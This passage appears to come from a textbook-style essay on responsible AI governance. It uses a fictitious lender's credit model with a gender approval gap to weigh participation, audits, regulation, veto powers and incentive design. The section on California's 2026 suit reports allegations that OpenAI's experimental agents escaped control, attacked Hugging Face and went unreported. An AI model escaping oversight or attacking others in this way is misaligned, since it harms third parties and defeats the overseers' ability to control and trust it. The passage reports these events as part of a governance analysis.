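People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance, so an engineer who tries to guess what the affected people want could easily guess wrong. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that the survey does not explain people's choices. Even a clear majority would not settle the matter, because the creditworthy women the lender rejects would still have a complaint if 60 per cent of the public accepted its seven-point gap. Jakesch and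 colleagues make the more modest suggestion that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify decisions that go against widely held preferences.

### Informing, consulting and sharing a decision

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks the ways American officials involved residents in planning by how much power the residents gained. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people are in the middle because officials could listen and still decide as they liked. The table applies three levels of participation to the lender's credit model.

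| Level | What the lender does | What happens if applicants reject the seven-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains the model on its website | They can complain or borrow elsewhere |
| Consulting | Asks a panel of past applicants what gap is acceptable | The head of consumer loans reads their answer and decides |
| Sharing the decision | Needs the panel's agreement before release | The lender must change the model or persuade the panel |

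Applicants can have seats on a committee without sharing in its decisions. If three applicants sit with six managers and the majority decides, the managers can win every vote. The applicants would have a veto if the rules also required at least two of the three applicants to agree.

A veto can have bad results too. The lender's new model approves more applicants than the old one, so a panel that blocked it over the gap might keep loans from many women as well as men. To decide sensibly, the panel would need to know how the old model treated women, and only the lender can tell it.

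### What participation has changed

Companies rarely do more than consult affected people. Delgado and colleagues analysed recent research projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects asked people for their preferences but seldom let them decide matters such as whether to build the system. People who first see a system after its purpose is fixed can improve its details but have little chance to object to the system itself.

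*Going public* (Groves and colleagues, 2023) examines public participation in commercial AI laboratories through 12 interviews with practitioners and other experts. The interviewees thought participation was good but expensive, and the work was scattered around their companies. General-purpose models made participation harder still, since it was unclear whom to ask about a system that almost anyone might use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* similarly reports that companies have begun to involve outsiders but often struggle to do so meaningfully.

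Input can change a system when it comes early and the organisation has agreed to use it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose who gets a donation, and the final algorithm combined these models by counting each one's choice as a vote. Lee and colleagues report that this made food distribution fairer and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. The charity had no growth target that conflicted with what participants wanted. An organisation that does, such as a lender, might find the method harder to accept.

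The AI company Anthropic tried something similar in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list and found it less biased than a comparable model trained on the company's list. When it released Claude 3 the following year, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for people with disabilities. The public did affect the product, but Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to use.

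### Google's council and Axon's board

Outside experts may have more influence than a panel of customers because they know the technology and because journalists listen to them. Google announced a board of outside experts, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. It had eight members and planned four meetings that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition. It could advise Google but not stop a product.

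More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. The employees' opposition led Google to cancel the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

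Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and let it see products during development and publish reports. In 2019, the board recommended against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the technology at that time.

In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

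Neither board could veto anything, but Axon's members had information, a published record and reputations that the company wanted to benefit from. Their vote did not stop the announcement, but their resignations and the public outcry probably contributed to the pause. Board members can only resign once, though, and the company can then appoint new ones, as Axon did. The earlier success did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

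A company can choose to give outsiders binding power. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether an individual post stays up, but its policy recommendations are only advisory. The board therefore could not have ordered Facebook to extend the ranking change that Anna Stepanov proposed in 2020, which would have affected far more posts than the board could review.

### Private and public audits

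Auditors face the same problem, since clients can choose not to act on their findings. Most auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which Ali and colleagues cite, had experienced this. For that paper, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic audits and interviewed ten leading figures in the field. They want the law to require independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm.

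Outsiders may influence companies most when they publish what they find. In 2018, the audit *Gender Shades* tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified a person's sex from a photograph. It named the companies and found by far the most errors for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

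The companies were not chosen at random, so those in the first audit might have improved anyway. The fix also made their products better without requiring them to give up any obvious source of revenue. A public audit would put less pressure on a lender whose unfair model was more profitable than a fair one, unless the bad publicity drove away customers or attracted a regulator.

### Regulation and budgets

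Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* to find out what persuades companies to spend more on responsible AI. All the interviewees mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. One who worked in finance doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets".

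A law can change a company's decisions before it is passed. One participant's company already followed stricter rules than the law required because it expected the law to change. Others hoped that voluntary work would persuade regulators to leave them alone. But one participant saw a reason not to do anything extra, because a future law might require something different.

Five of the 16 also described how regulation, or fear of it, had hindered responsible AI work. Rules that restrict the use of data on race or sex can prevent a company from measuring whether it discriminates, and one participant's company collected people's pronouns instead of their gender to get around this. Another participant warned that a uniform requirement makes people do work that does not suit their product.

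Wang and colleagues relied on what people said had influenced their companies, and did not examine budgets. Two of the three researchers worked for a responsible AI company, which benefits when its customers worry about regulation. Still, the participants had reason to know what influenced their companies, because the researchers chose people with insight into how those companies set priorities.

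Spending on responsible AI does not guarantee better models. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. The law sets no limit on bias and does not require employers to fix what the auditor finds. An employer could therefore comply while reporting severe bias every year. This would be means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a practice without achieving its purpose.

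For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. Only 18 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice for applicants. The law largely leaves employers to decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other employers were breaking it.

### German codetermination

A law can also give employees a share in company decisions. Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022), in *German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"*, studied how German start-ups put ethics into practice. They argue that new ethical practices last longer when they fit existing habits, and that these habits have national histories. One German tradition is codetermination, which gives employees a say in how companies are run.

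Under German law, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. These rights come much closer to sharing a decision than anything Google or Axon offered its outside board.

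The works council, however, represents employees, not loan applicants. It could block software that tracks how quickly the lender's staff process applications, but it has no similar right over a model that turns down too many women. Staff must also elect a council before they can use these rights, and many start-ups have none. Codetermination therefore supports the claim that companies can operate under a veto more than the claim that this veto protects customers.

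### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will regulate the lender's model directly if the lender operates in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. But in May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules for such uses by 16 months. The table draws on the Commission's guide and on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

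| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |
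| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The postponed duties for credit scoring still include risk management, data governance and human oversight, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Providers must also document their systems and monitor them after release. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Breaking these rules can bring a provider a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

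The Act does not set a maximum gap between men and women. The provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for credit scoring it generally checks its own compliance. The lender would therefore still need a norm of responsible use. The reviewer would gain a strong argument for one, because a regulator could ask how the lender decided that seven points was acceptable. She will not have that argument until the end of 2027, when the Act's high-risk duties start to apply, although discrimination law already applies to the lender in Europe.

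European banks welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). The practical reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, the European Parliament reports. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

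If companies start spending when they expect a law, they may stop when legislators postpone it. A bank that had hired people to prepare for August 2026 could reasonably ask whether it needed them yet. The delay could also improve companies' preparations, if it lets them build checks around finished standards instead of guessing what the standards will require. Nobody seems to have measured which happened.

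### California's suit against OpenAI

Regulators can also use older laws that do not mention AI. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

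The state alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to the complaint, OpenAI removed protections from models during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The agents were running on experimental models, so a check before release would have come too late to prevent the harm.

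The court has not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). A few days earlier, four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

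California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation by both defendants, the total would be $5 billion.

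The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Such an order could matter more than a small penalty, because OpenAI's managers could not set it aside to meet a launch date, as they can with a reviewer's advice.

The case could also give published commitments more force. California says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. It also says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, which would leave about two-thirds undisclosed. If the state wins on this point, a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it will risk legal liability as well as its reputation. Companies could respond by following their policies more closely or by making them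 vaguer. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues worked for a company that already kept quiet about its responsible AI work for fear of criticism.

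## What leadership must provide at each stage of MLOps

A regulator or a lawsuit can make it expensive for a company to ignore its own policies, but someone inside the company still has to decide whether to release a particular model. Engineers can measure a model's errors and reviewers can object to them, but neither group can forbid a profitable use, move money between departments or overrule the head of a business line.

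### The decisions at each stage

The table gives the decision that only leaders can make at each of the seven stages, with a possible answer for the fictitious lender.

| Stage | What leaders must decide | A possible answer at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Which uses the company forbids, whatever they would earn | No credit model may use health data |
| Data | How much to spend on finding out whom the data leave out | Enough to trace 5,000 men and 5,000 women who repaid past loans |
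| Training | How much profit or accuracy to give up for a fairer model | Up to 1 per cent of expected profit |
| Evaluation | How much harm is too much | A gap of more than three points between creditworthy men and women |
| Release | Who may stop a model, and who may overrule that person | The reviewer may stop it, and only the chief risk officer may grant an exception |
| Monitoring | Who answers alarms, and how quickly | A named manager, within two working days |
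| Withdrawal | When the model comes out of use | If the gap exceeds six points two months in a row |

A ban works best before anyone starts building, because after six months a team has a model to defend and its manager has promised to deliver it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes an early decision of this kind in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. According to its *AI RMF Core* (2023), a company that has worked out a system's likely effects should know enough to make "an initial go/no-go decision".

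The data budget determines whether the lender can tell if a model breaks the limit. Suppose the lender tests a model on 500 men and 500 women who repaid past loans, and the model approves 91 per cent of the men and 86 per cent of the women. The measured gap is five points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is almost four points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about one point to nine. With 5,000 of each, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points, and the lender can be fairly sure that the model exceeds a three-point limit. An engineer can do this calculation, but leadership must approve the cost of tracing another 9,000 borrowers.

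Executives should also set the limit before they see the results. If they already know that the gap is five points and the launch is three weeks away, they will find reasons to set the limit at six so that the launch can go ahead.

Alarms take more staff time than a company might expect. If the lender runs 20 models and checks each one weekly with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, it will get about 52 false alarms a year even if every model works properly. Unless someone has time to investigate the alarms, staff will learn to ignore them, including the real ones.

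It is even less clear who should respond when one company builds a model and another uses it. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something that still needs clarifying. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that some US agencies now use for AI.)

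American bank examiners have begun to ask about the last two stages. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, relays a Reuters report that examiners ask who may step in when a system fails, and whether the bank has an emergency shutdown and written backup plans. A shutdown is hard to use without a backup. If a lender has deleted its old credit model, switching off the new one stops all its lending, and few managers would want to order that.

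### Six supports and the evidence for them

An executive can make all seven decisions without changing what the company releases. The decisions need support from the company's routines, and researchers have tested some of these routines far more than others.

| Support | What goes wrong without it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Written norms | Every launch reopens the argument about what is acceptable | Partly tested: reading a code or policy changed little in experiments, but nobody seems to have tested an AI limit that a company enforces |
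| Appraisal that counts the work | Careful employees fall behind colleagues who ship | Partly tested: experiments show that goals draw effort away from other tasks, and a survey links incentives to audits |
| Staff and time | Reviews happen late or not at all | Practitioners' opinion |
| Independent review | The people who profit from a launch judge its risks | Mostly the opinion of practitioners and bank supervisors |
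| Protected routes for concerns | Leaders never hear about the problem | Practitioners' opinion |
| A record of overrides | Exceptions become routine and nobody notices | An untested proposal |

"Practitioners' opinion" does not mean that a support is useless, but people who have watched reviews fail have seldom seen the alternative.

Wang and colleagues found that companies rarely oppose responsible AI but often neglect it when other work competes for the same people. A protected budget for staff and time therefore seems sensible, but the finding does not show how large it should be or whether the extra reviewers it paid for would find more harm.

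### Veto powers

The best-known case for several of these supports comes from Rakova and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee said many volunteers did not know how to present this work in their performance evaluations. Some volunteers had risked their careers by investigating models that were about to go live.

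Interviewees wanted to correct the misaligned incentives they described by including responsible AI in product teams' performance indicators and giving credit in appraisals for work that is hard to count. Most also hoped that every new feature would eventually need a responsible AI review before release. But a review may not be enough. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had raised ethical concerns without success, because "more senior people are making the decisions".

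Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary company with common problems. Several groups wanted the company to ask first whether it should use AI for the task at all, and to stop work if the answer was no. They recommended that a decision to stop be final, and that veto powers exist at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members.

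Giving people at many levels a veto could stop many harmless models. If ten people can each block a release, each wrongly objects to 3 per cent of sound models, and their mistakes are independent, they will block about 26 per cent of sound models (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The company could reduce this by letting many people pause a model but only a few keep it stopped. At the lender, any employee might be able to pause a release for two days to give the reviewer time to investigate. The reviewer could then stop the model unless the chief risk officer granted an exception.

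Under this arrangement, a reviewer's decision can be overruled, although the groups wanted it to be final. A record of overrides partly makes up for this, because anyone who overrules a reviewer must sign and explain the decision. The record should also show what happened to the model afterwards, so that the board can tell whether the overrides were mistakes.

The workshop participants already cared about responsible AI, and they were advising a hypothetical company. Rakova and colleagues offered the recommendations as a starting point for experiments, but few such experiments have followed.

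### The "license to critique"

Someone with veto power can use it only on problems that employees raise. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied what people feel able to say when their team discusses AI ethics. It took the phrase "license to critique" from research on environmental standards in companies, which found that a standard can legitimise some criticisms while tacitly ruling out others. A fairness checklist might similarly make it easier to talk about fairness but harder to ask whether the company should build the product.

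The study involved 16 people in four existing teams: two at a multinational technology company, one at a media streaming company and one made up of activists. Each team spent an hour and a half playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or locusts. In individual interviews afterwards, all but one participant compared the game with their usual discussions.

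The company teams often limited their usual discussions to what was in "scope", which let them set a concern aside without deciding whether it was right. One participant recalled that when someone raised the climate impact of large language models, it fell on "deaf ears". Engineers dismissed some harms as edge cases that would never happen. The companies' review tools contributed to this because their questions were narrow, such as whether a model used protected demographic data, and covered little about wider effects on society.

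Participants also paid attention to who was listening. One talked during the game about surveillance software on company laptops but said she would not raise it in front of managers. Another had heard that she was "too negative" and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. However, members of the one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely.

The game got people talking. Although his team often discussed safety, one man told his teammates for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. But another participant had noticed in earlier training that people became defensive when discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help people find colleagues who share their concerns.

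A company that wants to hear about problems therefore needs more than a friendly discussion. The lender could let an engineer take a concern to the chief risk officer without going through the manager who writes her appraisal. Its review form could also ask her about concerns the other questions don't cover. These suggestions are reasonable inferences from 16 people's experiences, but the study did not test them. Many of the teams the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, so the study may have missed the worst workplaces.

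### Executive pay and security at Microsoft

Microsoft has gone further than most companies in tying pay to security, a goal that competes with speed and, like responsible AI, has successes that are hard to see. In April 2024, a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

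The next month, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on its security plans. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that security would determine one-third of the individual performance element of each senior leader's bonus. In August, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's appraisal.

For the most senior people, the sums are small relative to their total pay. Microsoft paid its chief executive, Satya Nadella, $79.1 million for the year to June 2024, about $71 million of it in shares. He asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million, a reduction equal to about 7 per cent of the pay he received. The change for other employees may matter more, because an ordinary engineer depends more on a good appraisal.

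The results so far are hard to interpret. Microsoft reported that by September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive customer environments from its cloud, which gave attackers fewer ways in. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, after a first patch had failed to fix them fully. The number of removals does not measure how many intrusions the company prevented. Nor do the SharePoint attacks show that the pay policy failed, since the software was old and attackers may have been trying harder. Microsoft changed its pay, engineering rules and security management at about the same time, so even a clear improvement would not show that pay had caused it.

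A responsible AI bonus would have the same problem, because it is easier to count completed checks than careful ones. A safer first step would be for the lender to remove loan growth from the chief risk officer's bonus, since that does not require measuring fairness work.

### NIST, ISO and the bank regulators

Leaders can base these arrangements on NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and American guidance for banks, which all describe what an organisation should have in place. The lender would still have to make its own decision.

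| | NIST framework, Govern function | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 5 | US bank guidance on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and assigns authority | Reviewers have the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed |
| Intended users | Any organisation | Any organisation | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
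| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, though auditors can certify compliance | Not enforceable in itself |
| Status in December 2026 | 2023 version, with a draft successor out for comment | Published in December 2023 | Revised in April 2026 |

The Govern function comes closest to covering the whole list of leadership decisions. Organisations that follow it determine their tolerance for risk, document who does what, plan how to phase systems out and encourage a "safety-first mindset". Each organisation makes these decisions for itself, so a lender with a 20-point limit could follow the function as fully as one with a three-point limit. None of the 19 subcategories mentions pay or promotion.

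The framework is also changing. According to a note now on the opening page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction probably affects Govern's recommendation that diverse teams inform decisions about risk. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps Govern as one of its four functions.

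ISO/IEC 42001 places more specific duties on top management. Executives must make the AI policy fit the company's strategy and build the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes. The standard's list of controls also includes a process for reporting concerns. An outside auditor can check all this, which gives the standard more force than a framework that companies apply to themselves. But a certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it does not show that a particular model treats people fairly.

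The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has the clearest account of what a reviewer needs. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed, and says these experts need "organizational standing and influence" as well as expertise and independence. By this test, the lender's reviewer had the expertise but lacked the standing.

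The 2011 version listed incentives alongside competence and influence, and said that well-designed pay could strengthen a reviewer's incentive to object. The 2026 version replaces incentives with independence. It still warns that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but it no longer discusses pay, and it gives a bank's board no specific duties.

Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

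The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about these systems on their own. The OCC (2026) has since filled part of this gap with a framework for bank examiners. The framework covers generative systems and agents, including those that banks use in credit decisions, and suggests questions about permitted uses, accountability and independent challenge.

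The lender's credit model is neither generative nor an agent, so the April guidance would apply to it if the lender were a large bank. But the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences. A reviewer who used only that definition would treat the rejection of creditworthy women as a problem only if it cost the bank money. The lender can borrow the idea of effective challenge, but its reviewers also have to challenge the model on harm to applicants.

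### The lender's decision

The lender's executives have now agreed the three-point limit. Engineers have reduced the gap from seven points to five, so the model would approve 91 per cent of creditworthy men and 86 per cent of creditworthy women. They need another six weeks to raise the women's rate to 88.5 per cent, which would reduce the gap to 2.5 points. The head of consumer loans estimates that waiting would cost the lender $2 million.

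First, suppose the lender has the limit but none of the other supports. It tested the model on only 500 men and 500 women, so the head of consumer loans can truthfully say that the real gap might be one point. The policy does not say who may grant exceptions, so he decides himself, although his bonus depends on loan growth. The reviewer does not challenge him because he writes her appraisal.

He releases the model and asks the engineers to close the gap in the next version, but they soon have a new target and nobody checks whether they have closed it. About 1,000 creditworthy women apply each week, so the lender turns down 25 a week whom the corrected model would have approved. Six months after the correction could have been ready, the total is 650, and the lender's files show that a fairness review took place.

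Now suppose that all the supports are in place. The test used 5,000 men and 5,000 women, so nobody can dismiss the gap as noise. The reviewer stops the release, and her appraisal gives her credit for finding the problem. The head of consumer loans has to ask the chief risk officer for an exception. The chief risk officer, whose bonus does not depend on loan growth, first asks how the old model treats applicants. It approves 80 per cent of creditworthy men and 78 per cent of creditworthy women. The table assumes that 1,000 creditworthy men also apply each week.

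| Choice for the next six weeks | Creditworthy men approved | Creditworthy women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 4,800 | 4,680 |
| Use the new model | 5,460 | 5,160 |

Waiting would keep the lender within its limit, but 480 creditworthy women and 660 creditworthy men would not get loans. She can also use these figures to check the cost of delay. If defaults are ignored, $2 million over 1,140 loans is about $1,750 a loan, which the finance department can compare with past profits.

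She grants a written exception for six weeks. During that time, loan officers will re-examine every applicant the model narrowly rejects. If the correction is not ready by the deadline, the bank will automatically go back to the old model. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests similar precautions when a bank urgently needs a model it has not finished validating, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

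The lender releases the model on the same day in both versions, but only the second gives anyone a strong reason to finish the correction. If the head of consumer loans misses the deadline, he loses the extra business he wanted from the model. The exception also goes into a record that the board reads every quarter. If the chief risk officer has granted nine of the last ten requests for exceptions, the directors should ask whether the limit still has any effect.

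The answer would be different if the old model had been better. If it had approved 90 per cent of creditworthy men and 90 per cent of creditworthy women, releasing the new model would have meant 240 fewer creditworthy women getting loans over six weeks. The chief risk officer should then refuse the exception and accept the $2 million loss. The supports cannot guarantee that she will, since the chief executive could still put pressure on her, but he would know that her reasons and his would reach the board.

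### Speed, paperwork and small firms

Many managers will object that gates slow products down. Nobody seems to have measured how much ethical gates in MLOps delay releases, but research on ordinary software partly supports the objection. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported survey findings that teams delivered more slowly when a manager or board outside the team had to approve changes, and that their changes failed just as often. The approvals may not have caused the delays, since slow teams may attract more oversight. The finding about failures may not apply to ethical gates, because the research counted technical faults such as outages, which a colleague on the team can often spot. A colleague who shares the launch target is less likely to object to a model that is unfair but has no technical faults.

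The finding is still a good reason not to send every model to a committee. If the lender releases 40 models a year and spends two weeks reviewing each, the reviews take 80 weeks of work. If it fully reviews only the five used to decide who gets a loan, the full reviews take 10 weeks. The OCC's framework for examiners recommends stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may need more scrutiny than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

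Some practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues argued that it is much cheaper to deal with a problem before launch than afterwards. This is plausible for a credit model that might lead to a lawsuit, but less so when the people harmed never find out. Leaders who defend gates only as a way to save money will be unable to justify a gate that costs more than it saves.

Gates can also turn into paperwork. One participant in the study by Widder and colleagues expected resistance to ethics discussions if people saw them as a checklist to complete before release. Longer forms are unlikely to help. The lender could instead have a second reviewer repeat a few assessments each year without seeing the first reviewer's answers. If the two often disagree, the lender is not learning much about its models from the form. The repeat reviews would take staff time, so they would also test whether executives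 meant what they said about the budget.

The burden of a review is heavier for small firms because much of the cost is fixed. A $50,000 review adds 50 cents to the cost of each loan for a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year, but $50 for one that makes 1,000. Nunn considers full audit frameworks too heavy for businesses new to AI ethics, and suggests that they start with one tool and add others as they gain experience. American bank regulators make similar allowances. The April guidance is mainly for large banks, and the OCC does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

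Small banks still face questions about AI. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. The tiers should help small banks if most of their systems fall into the lower ones. A small firm can also benefit from being careful. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues, who worked for a hiring company with fewer than 100 employees, said the company would not win customers unless underserved communities and small businesses trusted it.

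Many small lenders buy their credit models instead of building them. Before they sign, they can ask the seller for test results by sex and age, and include a right to switch the model off in the contract. But the seller's results may not hold for a small lender's own customers, and a lender that makes only 1,000 loans a year may take a long time to find out. Several small lenders that use the same model could share the cost of an independent test. Each lender's owner would still have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, a discussion that is uncomfortable but costs little.
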